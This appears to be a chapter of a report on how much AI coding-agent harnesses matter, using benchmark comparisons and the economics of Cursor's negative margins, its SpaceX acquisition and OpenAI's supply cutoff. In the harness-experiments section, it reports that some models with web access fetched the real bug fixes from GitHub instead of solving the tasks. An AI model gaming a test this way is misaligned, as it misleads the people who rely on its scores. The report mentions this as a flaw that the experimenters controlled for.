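Beckett (2026) argues in *The Harness Is The Product (and Other Hot Takes)* that a good model in a great harness beats a great model in a mediocre one. If so, an application company could buy whichever model is cheapest and still have the best product. But for premise 4a to hold, the harness must also be hard to copy.

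### One bug from start to finish

Suppose an online shop applies a discount twice when a customer pays with a gift card, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness with parts they could switch on and off. It would handle the request roughly like this.

As with the lawyer's question, the harness starts by sending the model its standing instructions, its list of tools and the request. It sends this opening text again at every step, because the model remembers nothing between requests. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this text at 16,600 tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness from Princeton. Over 40 steps that comes to 664,000 tokens for Claude Code and 32,000 for mini-SWE-agent,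 though most of these tokens are stored text, which is cheap.

The model acts by calling tools that the harness runs. This harness has tools to read, write, edit, list and search files, fetch a web page, and run any command in a shell, the text window where programmers type commands. Mini-SWE-agent has only the shell.

In the example, the model requests every file that mentions gift cards, reads the most likely one and finds two functions that both subtract the discount. It then requests that the harness delete one of the subtractions. The loop continues until the model replies without requesting a tool. If the model makes the same request five times in a row, the harness sends a reminder to try something else. After eight identical failures, the harness ends the run.

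By now the text may hold several long files and test logs, and the context window is filling up. At 60 percent of the usable window, the harness replaces old tool results with short placeholders. If the text still grows to 85 percent, the model writes a summary to replace the oldest steps. Cutting too much can increase token use. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a trial of a program that shortens the output of commands. The model sometimes ran a command again to recover the missing text, and the average task used more tokens.

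The harness also checks each action before carrying it out. It refuses to touch files outside the project or to overwrite a file that the model hasn't read. It allows or blocks other actions, or asks the developer to decide. Correcting the price calculation probably needs no approval, but deleting the record of past orders should require it.

After every edit, the harness runs a quick check for mistakes such as a misspelt variable name and shows the model what it found. The model then asks to run the shop's own tests, and if one fails, it works from the error message in the next step.

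Some harnesses also choose the model. GitHub's Copilot, a coding agent that works with more than 20 models, has an experimental mode that picks one of three plans for each request, according to GitHub's *Project HydraFusion*. The first plan uses a single model throughout. The second starts with a cheap model and switches to a stronger one if the answer fails a quality check. In the third, a model from a different family reviews the first model's draft, and the first model then revises it. The gift card bug is easy to test, so a cheap model could reasonably try it first.

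### Experiments that change only the harness

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 tasks that an agent must complete through a command line. It comes with a plain harness, Terminus 2, which was not designed for any one company's models. The official leaderboard has results for six models in both Terminus 2 and the harness built by each model's own developer.

| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
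|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

The maker's harness scores higher in five of the six rows. But each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so several of the differences could be due to chance.

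Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports the opposite for two of these models. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4 percent in Terminus 2 and 57.3 percent in Codex, and Opus 4.8 scored 71.9 percent in Terminus 2 and 69.7 percent in Claude Code. The two testers' scores for GPT-5.5 are nearly the same in Terminus 2 but 26 points apart in Codex, so they probably set Codex up differently. Setup can have a large effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one.

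Faults in a benchmark can also look like differences between harnesses. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, some of which had allowed too little time or memory. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose from 58.0 to 70.1 percent after the repair, while Terminus 2 with the same model rose only from 62.9 to 63.8, so Claude Code went from 5 points behind to 6 ahead. For the unrepaired version, Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores from 58.0 to 81.8 percent for what appears to be the same model in ten harnesses. The tasks are public, so the makers of the leading agents could have tuned their agents on the test.

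Liu and Han ran the most careful comparison. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged because an agent rarely solves exactly the same set of tasks twice. They also cut the agents off from the internet, because in early runs with web access the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71 percent of their attempts.

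The main test used the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. Repeating a run changed the outcome of 13 percent of the tasks, or about 6 of the 45. Switching the harness also changed 13 percent, while switching the model changed 26 percent. On 445 easier problems, with four of the models, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points. One of the seven models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also did spreadsheet and data analysis tasks, and no harness was reliably better at those either.

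These results contradict Beckett's ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hard problems in every harness, and no other company's model solved more than 27 in any harness. The harness did matter for some weaker models, but in opposite directions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the hard problems in OpenCode and 20 or 21 in mini-SWE-agent. On the easier set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit, which probably explains part of that gap, and its makers could fix this. *Pairing Matters* (2026), which combined six harnesses with three models, also found that results depend on which harness is paired with which model.

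METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion in February with a different measure, the time horizon, which is roughly how long a human expert needs for tasks the model has an even chance of completing. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with two harnesses of its own. ReAct is a bare loop, and Triframe has the model propose several actions at each step and rate them. METR resampled its tasks many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, effectively a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, though that difference could be due to chance. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version made for Codex that might have done better there. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

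Companies that sell harnesses also report little difference between them. GitHub ran Copilot against Claude Code and Codex with the same models on five benchmarks and found that the differences in success rate were within the normal variation between runs. *Bug Fixing*, Microsoft's test on its own business software, puts Claude Code 2 points ahead of Copilot with Opus 4.7 and 1 point behind with Opus 4.6. Microsoft owns GitHub, so both have an interest in showing that Copilot keeps up, but their results agree with the independent ones.

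A harness raises success when the model's context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a window of 20,480 tokens. Shortening old tool results and stepping in when the model got stuck raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169. Fan and colleagues found that this benefit shrinks as the window grows. On SWE-bench Verified, managing the history added an average of 35.7 points with a window of 32,000 tokens and 2.7 points with 128,000. This part of the harness is necessary, but even simple versions provide most of the benefit.

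### Cost and ease of use

The harness has a larger effect on cost, though the effect again depends on the model. Liu and Han found that an attempt with Opus 5.5 cost 39 to 42 cents in all three harnesses. With the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved problem cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, and Claude Code did not solve detectably more problems. Part of the difference comes from Claude Code's long opening text and from its keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history. A light harness can still be expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest opening text but used the most tokens, because it took 141 steps and Claude Code took 104.

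Reports of much larger differences are doubtful. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With one of the models, Goose's reported use was about 13,500 tokens per attempt over 18 steps, or 750 tokens a step. That is too few for a harness that sends its instructions and the whole history at every step. The count for Goose probably leaves out most of the repeated text, so the true difference may be much closer to Liu and Han's three- or fourfold difference.

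Choosing a cheaper model for easy work may save more. In GitHub's tests, HydraFusion cost 67 percent less than Opus 5 alone on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and scored 4.9 points higher. On two other benchmarks it cost 36 and 65 percent less but scored 1.5 and 0.1 points lower. These are estimates for the best configuration, which GitHub had tuned on the same three benchmarks, so customers will probably save less.

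A new model can erase such a saving. Vals AI lists Opus 5 at 84.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for 89 cents a task, and its successor, Opus 5.5, at 87.6 percent for 50 cents. Anthropic's customers got most of that benefit by changing one setting. But a harness that can use any model can add the new one. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4.1, Snorkel AI lists Copilot Fusion, apparently a version of HydraFusion, at 71.2 percent, and Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.8 percent each.

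Benchmarks barely measure how pleasant or safe a harness is to use, because the agents run with no one watching. Vats and Golev found that harnesses with similar scores failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands more often handed in a wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. Those differences would matter to a developer who has to check the work. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, which may be where much of the engineering helps.

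### Models trained inside their harness

A company that owns both the model and the harness can train the two together. During reinforcement learning, the model practises inside that harness and learns its tool names, reply format and error messages. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues note in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) that AI companies reportedly optimise some models, including Claude, for particular harnesses. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison (2026) describes the company's coding agent as "Codex = Model + Harness + Surfaces", where the surfaces are the programs and web pages through which people use it.

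A model can fail in an unfamiliar harness. When Fan and colleagues removed every tool but the shell, the smallest model they tested, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 30B, kept calling tools that no longer existed. Two thirds of its Terminal-Bench runs ended that way, after an average of 15 steps instead of 71. Liu and Han cite another study in which models fine-tuned on the records of one harness scored as much as 29 points lower in a different one. Before that training, the same models' scores varied far less between harnesses.

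Some of OpenAI's models show a gap of the same size. In Snorkel AI's figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored 77.3 percent in Codex and 54.8 in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1 and 36.9. Joint training is a natural explanation, though different settings could also have contributed. The gap has since narrowed to about 5 points for GPT-5.5. Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 was at most about 4 points better in Claude Code than in rival harnesses, and perhaps no better.

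Rivals can also adapt their harnesses, because they can see from outside how the model behaves. *The codex-rs Architecture* (2026) reports that Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, has been open source since April 2025. Anyone can therefore read which tools an OpenAI model is designed to use and offer the same ones. *GitHub Copilot CLI Agent vs Codex CLI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 GitHub made GPT-5.3-Codex, the model behind Codex, the default for Copilot's business customers. A model company that sells access to outsiders has a reason to keep its models usable in other harnesses, at least while those sales matter to it.

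Joint training gives model companies a head start over independent harness makers, because they can prepare a harness before the model's release, while everyone else starts on the day. *Models Aren't Moats* adds that a harness tuned to one model needs rework before it suits another. Independent harness makers can respond by training their own models. Cursor, the maker of a popular code editor, adapted an existing model into its own coding model, Composer, but soon needed more compute than it had. Joint training therefore mostly benefits model companies, which is the opposite of what premise 4a claims.

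### Parts that better models no longer need

Some parts of a harness make up for a model's weaknesses, so they may become unnecessary as models improve. Fan and colleagues tested this by switching off the planning tool, which the model uses to write and update a list of steps. The tool raised Nemotron-3 30B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6 to 25.2 percent. With the 550B version, the largest, it lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points but cut spending by 30 percent, mostly by removing repeated checks.

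The special file tools followed the same pattern. Without them, the smallest model's success fell from 25.2 to 10.2 percent. The largest model's success rose from 65.8 to 69.4 percent and its cost halved, probably because it could combine several operations in one shell command. Mistral Medium 3.5 was an exception. With only the shell, it did better on Terminal-Bench, but its success on SWE-bench fell by 23 points. Strong models hardly needed the tool that retrieves text the harness has cut from the history.

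Liu and Han found something similar in a commercial product, Claude Code. They tested Opus 5 on the 45 hardest problems using a year-old release, the current release without its file-editing tools, and the current release without its shell. Each time, the model's total was within one problem of its normal result. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested a fixed model with 35 consecutive releases of one harness. According to Liu and Han's summary, the score did not improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled.

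This is strong evidence that a large stock of hand-written harness code doesn't protect its owner, but weaker evidence that harnesses will disappear. All of these experiments kept some loop, some tools and some limit on the history, and a company would still want permission checks however good the model was. The experiments also used single tasks with a clear test at the end, and agents that work for days, or in teams, may need new parts that models can't yet replace. Caldwell and U (2026), in *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot*, observe that each new generation of models tends to use more tokens per task, which makes savings in the harness more valuable.

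### The cost of copying a harness

Even a useful harness earns little if competitors can build the same thing in a few months, and AI has made building one much cheaper. GitHub used Copilot to rebuild the software that runs the Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust, a fast programming language (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). The rewrite took about fourteen and a half weeks and 128 separate batches of changes, with people reviewing the work, while GitHub kept releasing new versions (InfoQ, 2026, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*).

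Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that the headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and 120,000 dollars' worth of tokens. The tokens cost 15 cents a line, and their total cost was about half a year's pay for an engineer who costs 250,000 dollars a year. The full cost was higher, because this figure leaves out the pay of the people who directed and reviewed the work. Even so, Toub thinks a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents.

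*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a second, faster case, in which one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from another language to Rust in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and had early access to Claude Fable 5, so few competitors could have done the same that month.

Both teams were rewriting software they already owned. The old program served as an exact description of what the new one should do, so agents could compare the two piece by piece. Copying a rival's harness can be harder, because the company may have only the finished product to study. But the code for some of the best harnesses is public, including Codex, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and outsiders have taken apart closed ones. *Models Aren’t Moats* cites an analysis of about 512,000 lines of Claude Code that classed 98.4 percent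 as ordinary program code. AI can also write large systems with no original to follow. OpenAI reports that three engineers directing Codex produced about a million lines in five months.

Easy copying also helps the leader, whose own engineers can build new features just as quickly. Beckett thinks that ideas appear in open-source harnesses first and reach commercial products about three months later. If so, a new feature would earn a premium for about three months, less than the four months by which open-weight models trail the frontier.

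### What stays scarce

For coding, then, the program itself is close to what Teece calls a generic asset. But an established harness company can also learn from its users' sessions, which a newcomer doesn't get by copying the code. GitHub built one of its benchmarks, CheckpointBench, from real Copilot sessions, and it tests most changes on live users before keeping them. Judging by the experiments, this knowledge would mainly lower costs rather than raise success rates, and Anthropic and OpenAI collect it too.

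The freedom to combine models may be a longer-lasting advantage for independent harnesses. Copilot can send easy work to a cheaper Chinese model, which Anthropic has little reason to do for its customers. But this doesn't give independent harnesses an advantage over each other, because they can all buy the same models.

*Models Aren't Moats* gives four reasons why a harness might withstand competition: expertise built into the software, access to the customer's data, a fit with the way people work, and a company that answers for mistakes. Only the first is mainly code. Someone who copied the legal research service's program would still lack the law firm's files, the firm's permission to connect to them, and a signed promise to take responsibility for a wrong citation.

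Even the first reason may be stronger in law than in programming. A coding agent can run tests to check its work, and so can a company copying the agent. No test can show whether a legal argument will persuade a judge, so rivals need lawyers to assess their copy. Nearly all the published experiments measure programming, so they provide almost no evidence about such fields. An application company relying on premise 4a would have the best chance where good work is hard to check, and it would need the customer's trust and data as well as its own software.

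## Whether companies that build on other firms' models can keep their profits

If rivals can copy a coding harness, an independent application company has to rely on customer loyalty for its profit. But even loyal customers can be unprofitable, because the company pays a supplier for every token they use. The best-documented example is Cursor, the code editor made by the start-up Anysphere. By 2026 it had billions of dollars in annualised revenue, and two of its main suppliers sold competing products. It gave up its independence that August.

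### Cursor's growth and gross margin

Michael Truell and three fellow students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Anysphere in 2022. They wanted to improve on VS Code, Microsoft's open-source code editor, and released Cursor in March 2023, according to 鲍, in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. Cursor's yearly revenue grew tenfold in less than a year to pass 1 billion dollars by the end of 2025, and was running at about 2 billion a year in February 2026. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, cites a Reuters report from June that put annualised revenue from business customers alone at 2.6 billion. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* implies a total of about 4 billion.

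Sacra also puts Cursor's gross margin at about −20 percent, which means Cursor spent about 1.20 dollars on direct costs for each dollar of revenue. In 2023, Bornstein and colleagues had estimated 20 to 40 cents for application companies. On 4 billion dollars of revenue, Cursor would lose about 800 million a year before paying salaries. Its 700 employees would add about 175 million to that loss, assuming they cost 250,000 dollars each.

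The margin is an outside estimate, and growth may account for part of it, since companies give away tokens to attract new users. But 鲍 also describes the gross margin as persistently negative.

### The arithmetic of a flat subscription

Suppose a hundred users each pay 20 dollars a month for a coding agent. Ninety of them use 6 dollars' worth of tokens each, and the other ten use 150 dollars' worth each. The company takes in 2,000 dollars, spends 540 on the light users and 1,500 on the heavy ones, and loses 40 dollars. It earns a 70 percent margin on the light users, but loses more than that profit on the heavy ones. If two or three of the light users became heavy users, the gross margin would fall to about −20 percent, the figure Sacra gives for Cursor.

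| A hundred users, dollars per month | Revenue | Cost of tokens | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 20 dollars | 2,000 | 2,040 | −40 |
| Fee covers 20 dollars of tokens, extra tokens at cost | 3,300 | 2,040 | 1,260 |
| The same, but heavy users cut back to 60 dollars of tokens | 2,400 | 1,140 | 1,260 |
| No fee, all tokens at cost plus 20 percent | 2,448 | 2,040 | 408 |
| Flat fee, token prices halve | 2,000 | 1,020 | 980 |
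| Flat fee, token prices halve, everyone uses twice as many | 2,000 | 2,040 | −40 |
| Token prices halve, a rival forces the fee down to 9.80 dollars | 980 | 1,020 | −40 |

With metered billing, shown in the second row, the company no longer loses money on heavy users, but it earns nothing from them either, because each pays exactly what their tokens cost. All 1,260 dollars of profit come from the light users, who each pay 20 dollars and use 6 dollars' worth of tokens. A rival could offer a plan for 10 dollars that includes 10 dollars of tokens, take the ninety light users and still earn 4 dollars on each, leaving the first company with ten customers and no profit.

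When token prices halve, the company first gains 1,020 dollars a month. It keeps that money only if users don't increase their use and no rival cuts its fee. Users on a flat fee don't see the token price, so their use depends mostly on how much work an agent can do for them, which has risen quickly. A rival with the same costs can pass on the whole saving of 10.20 dollars per user and be no worse off than before. Competition then pushes the price of applications down to cost, as it does the price of tokens in Bertrand's model.

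Prices for the best models have fallen much less than prices for models that match last year's best, so a company whose users insist on the newest model, as programmers often do, saves little.

Cursor made the change from the first row of the table to the second in June 2025. Simplify, a job site that keeps notes on employers, reports that Cursor replaced limits on the number of requests with an allowance of computing at the model companies' list prices. A 20 dollar plan then bought about 225 requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, or about 9 cents a request. The cost of each request varied widely because long agent sessions cost far more than single questions. Some users ran out after a few prompts and received unexpected bills. Truell apologised for the poor communication and offered refunds for surprise charges between 16 June and 4 July.

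Metering did not make Cursor profitable, and its later price list suggests one reason. ChangeRadar's *Cursor* shows that in September 2026 the Ultra plan cost 200 dollars a month and included about 20 times the usage of the basic Pro plan. If Pro still cost 20 dollars and included 20 dollars of tokens, an Ultra customer could use 400 dollars' worth of tokens for 200 dollars. Cursor may well pay less than list price for tokens, and many customers won't use their full allowance, but it still gives its best terms to the users who cost it the most, presumably because they would otherwise go to a competitor. The paid plans also had "generous limits" for Grok, the model family of Cursor's new owner, a way to steer heavy users towards cheaper tokens.

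### When the supplier sells the same product

Cursor's most important supplier was Anthropic, and 鲍 reports that employees described the relationship as "weird". Before Claude Code launched, Anthropic's executives privately assured Cursor's managers that it was more of a research project than a major commercial product. By February 2026 Claude Code had annualised revenue of 2.5 billion dollars, about 500 million more than Cursor, and developers were saying on social media that they had cancelled Cursor and switched to it.

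One employee told reporters that Cursor had at one time provided 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue. That can't have been true late in 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1.4 billion dollars, so Cursor would have had to pay it at least 560 million, while Cursor's own revenue was still below 250 million a quarter. If the claim is right, it describes an earlier period, when Anthropic was much smaller.

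The supplier in this position can afford a price that its customer cannot. At a gross margin of 70 percent, the low end of Nishball and colleagues' estimate for Anthropic, tokens that the application company buys for 2,040 dollars cost the model company about 612 dollars to supply. If the model company sold the same subscription to the same hundred users, it would have about 1,388 dollars left over, whereas the application company loses 40. If both cut the fee to 10 dollars per user, the model company would still have about 388 dollars left while the application company would lose 1,040, a situation economists call a margin squeeze.

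It is less clear that the model company gains by squeezing the application company. The application company spends all its revenue on the model company's tokens, and the model company earns 1,428 dollars a month on them, slightly more than it would earn by serving the users itself. But if the application company moves half of the heavy users' work to another model, the model company sells it only 1,290 dollars of tokens and earns 903 dollars on them. It would then earn almost 500 dollars a month more by serving the users itself. Being able to switch models should protect an application company, but it also gives its suppliers a stronger reason to compete with it.

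Suppliers can also refuse to sell. In 2025 Anthropic cut off most direct access to its models for Windsurf, another coding application, while OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company. 鲍 reports that this precedent alarmed Cursor's managers once Claude Code became popular. A model company has good reason not to supply a rival's subsidiary, so an application company may lose its suppliers just as it finds a buyer.

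### Composer and the sale to SpaceX

On 5 January 2026 Truell called an urgent all-staff meeting and told employees that Cursor had to build its own models. The company already had a family of coding models called Composer, and it developed new versions from open-weight models by China's Moonshot. According to a company profile by Amplifying, the aim was to rely less on the frontier developers and control its own prices. Cursor says that more than 85 percent of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May, was its own, a figure that could refer to computing time, staff time or something else. The project would have taken far longer without a strong open-weight model to start from, so an application company benefited directly from what premise 1 describes.

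In the subscription example, suppose the company's own model costs a fifth as much per task as the supplier's, and heavy users accept it for half of their work. Each heavy user then costs 90 dollars instead of 150, and the loss of 40 dollars on 100 users becomes a surplus of 560. The saving averages 6 dollars per user per month. If developing the model costs 100 million dollars a year, the company needs about 1.4 million paying users to recover it. A small application company can't recover that cost, and a large one takes on the same recurring training costs as the model companies.

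A lack of computing power had hampered Cursor's growth, according to Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*. In April 2026 Cursor agreed to train models with SpaceX, the rocket company that had bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February. SpaceX supplied the GPUs, and Cursor contributed staff, datasets, prompts and code. SpaceX also received the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and would owe Cursor $10 billion if it declined.

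SpaceX used that right in June, days after listing its own shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The deal closed on 14 August. SpaceX paid in new shares, equal to about 3 percent of those already outstanding. The price was about 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue based on Sacra's figures, or 23 times the business revenue Reuters had reported.

On one reading, SpaceX's purchase of Cursor strongly supports premise 4a. Cursor's owners received shares worth 60 billion dollars for a company that lost money on every sale, and SpaceX wanted the two assets that application companies are supposed to own, data and a route to customers. Nordqvist reports that SpaceX, in its prospectus, described coding as a source of structured information and rapid feedback for training models, and Cursor as a way to distribute its AI to businesses. Musk has said that recent versions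 of Grok improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor's data.

But the data and the customers were worth that much to a buyer with a lot of chips and a weak position in coding. Cursor could not turn them into profit by itself and needed a company with chips, so its sale also supports premise 4b. The price is also open to doubt. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) asks how much more money xAI would need to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether SpaceX would do better to spend it on rockets and satellites.

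Cursor no longer publishes separate results. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX's AI division had revenue of 7.56 billion dollars in the third quarter, up from 2.56 billion in the second. SpaceX owned Cursor for the last 48 days of the third quarter. If Cursor's revenue was 2.6 to 4 billion dollars a year, it would have added 0.3 to 0.5 billion in that time, at most 7 percent of the division's revenue. Anthropic's contract to rent capacity from SpaceX would bring in 3.75 billion a quarter at the full monthly rate. So SpaceX probably got several times as much revenue from renting machines to Anthropic, Cursor's strongest competitor, as from Cursor.

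### OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor

Two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract to supply Cursor, and proposed to shut off access on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract permitted but refused to supply its next model, Astra. Its stated reason was that it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. According to OpenAI, Twitter broke a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

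Unlike Anthropic's decision about Windsurf, OpenAI's decision to stop supplying models to Cursor affected a company that had already prepared. In July, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had released a jointly trained model, Grok 4.5, and made it available on every Cursor plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, therefore judges OpenAI's leverage to be weaker than it looks. Truell said that OpenAI's models accounted for only 5 percent of Cursor's AI traffic, according to Hart (2026), in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*.

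Traffic probably understates the loss. According to Simplify's summary of a Wired report, Cursor was one of OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of 2026, and OpenAI expected more than 1 billion dollars of annualised revenue from it. If Cursor had 4 billion dollars of annualised revenue and a margin of −20 percent, its direct costs were about 4.8 billion, and OpenAI's 1 billion would be about a fifth of them. The traffic figure and this share of costs could both be right if customers used OpenAI's models for a few expensive tasks while small, cheap models completed lines of code all day. Those few tasks would be the ones for which customers most wanted a frontier model.

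OpenAI gave up about 2 percent of its annualised revenue in losing one of its five largest customers. A supplier that can absorb such a loss has a strong bargaining position, and the law gives the customer little help. Constantin points out that European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them.

Cursor's users can still use OpenAI's models by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, though several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with access that goes through Cursor (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*). These users pay OpenAI directly for tokens. That solves Cursor's problem with heavy users, but it also gives OpenAI a direct relationship with them, and OpenAI has its own coding agent to offer.

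### Fast growth at other companies

Lovable lets people create websites and small programs by describing what they want. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth*, report that its annual recurring revenue rose from 100 million dollars in July 2025 to more than 400 million in March 2026, while its staff grew from 45 to 146. That is 2.74 million dollars per employee, which is very high for a software company. If each employee cost 250,000 dollars a year, staff would cost only 9 percent of revenue.

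Revenue per employee is a poor guide to profit when the main cost isn't staff. Cursor took in about $5.7 million per employee, twice as much as Lovable, but made a gross loss of more than $1 million per employee. Many of Lovable's customers, unlike Cursor's, are not programmers. They may care less about having the newest model, which would lower Lovable's costs, but someone who has finished a website has less reason to keep subscribing than someone who writes code every day.

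Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and bought what remained of Windsurf in 2025, competes with Anthropic and OpenAI more directly. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reports that revenue is growing rapidly at Cognition and several other application companies despite competition from the model companies. Cognition is also spending cash quickly. Together with Cursor, these examples are good evidence that independent companies can win customers from the model companies, but much weaker evidence that they can serve those customers profitably.

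### What might protect an application company

Customer data is the protection with the clearest price, because SpaceX paid for Cursor's. But that data was mostly useful for training a model. Any company with enough compute can learn from records of which suggested edits programmers accepted, and the model companies have such records too. A law firm's files are different, because a research service needs them to answer the firm's current questions and can't use another firm's files instead.

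The evidence on whether customers stay is mixed. Developers publicly cancelled Cursor when Claude Code became popular, yet its annualised revenue rose from about 2 billion dollars in February to at least 2.6 billion in June. Revenue can grow like this even when many customers leave. A company that loses a third of its customers in a year can still grow by 30 percent if it signs up 63 new ones for every 100 it had at the start, but it has to pay to win them. Use per customer can also rise as agents do more work, which under metered billing raises revenue but not profit.

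Businesses are probably harder to win away than individual programmers. Cursor's Teams and Enterprise plans include central billing and a private marketplace where a company keeps its own rules, skills and plug-ins for the agent. Enterprise customers can also control which models their staff use and keep audit logs. Once a company's security staff have approved this setup and its teams have written their rules, switching to another editor takes real work. Popular AI advises teams to keep their prompts, project rules and tests in a form that works with any supplier, which would make them less dependent on both the application and the model.

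Distribution means being able to reach customers cheaply. Cursor says it serves 60 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. It might need only one team in each company to make that claim, though even one team gives its salespeople someone to call. Whether customers would notice a better offer from someone else matters more here than how many there are, and programmers notice quickly.

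Regulation could protect applications in fields such as law, medicine and tax, where someone has to answer for a mistake, by requiring new competitors to win approval as well as write software. Coding companies provide very little evidence about this, because selling a code editor doesn't require a licence. In Garicano and Saa-Requejo's example, the tax office's duty to justify its decisions would help a software supplier only if the supplier made that duty easier to meet.

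The price an application charges may matter more than any of these. Suppose the hundred users are lawyers who pay 300 dollars a month each and use the same 2,040 dollars' worth of tokens as the programmers. Revenue is 30,000 dollars and the gross margin is 93 percent. If the supplier doubles its prices, the margin is still 86 percent. The application company can largely ignore its supplier's prices as long as it can charge for the value of a lawyer's time rather than the cost of tokens. To keep charging 300 dollars, it needs to offer something that a rival can't offer for 30. Cursor's rival was Claude Code, whose maker paid far less for the same tokens.

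The freedom to choose among models partly protected Cursor. It had alternatives ready when OpenAI left, and by Truell's figure 95 percent of its traffic already ran on other models. An application that depended on a single supplier would have had eleven weeks to rebuild. But that freedom helped most after Cursor had trained a good model of its own, which few application companies can afford to do.

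### Companies that add AI to software people already pay for

Established software companies already have customers, and in Cursor's field the obvious example is Microsoft. It owned VS Code, the editor that Cursor's founders set out to improve, and GitHub, where many programmers store their code. It was also selling Copilot before Cursor's product existed. Cursor still reached a billion dollars of revenue in under three years, helped by VS Code being open source.

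Microsoft's better protection may be its lower costs. OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing and gives it a share of its revenue, so Microsoft gets back some of the money it spends on OpenAI's tokens, whereas Cursor got back none of what it paid for them. Microsoft has no such arrangement to reduce the cost of Copilot Cowork, which relies on Anthropic, a competitor.

Suppose an established company sells ordinary software to a hundred people at 30 dollars a month each, and running it costs 3 dollars per person. The company earns 2,700 dollars a month. If it adds the coding agent from the earlier example without raising the price, it spends another 2,040 dollars and earns only 660. If it adds the agent and raises the price by 20 dollars, and everyone pays, it earns 2,660, almost the same as before.

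Offering the agent as an optional extra for 20 dollars could be worse than either, because the heaviest users are the most likely to buy it. If all ten heavy users and twenty of the light ones sign up, the company takes in 600 dollars, spends 1,620 on tokens and loses 1,020. An established company therefore has good reason to include AI in the main price with strict limits on use, or to charge by the task.

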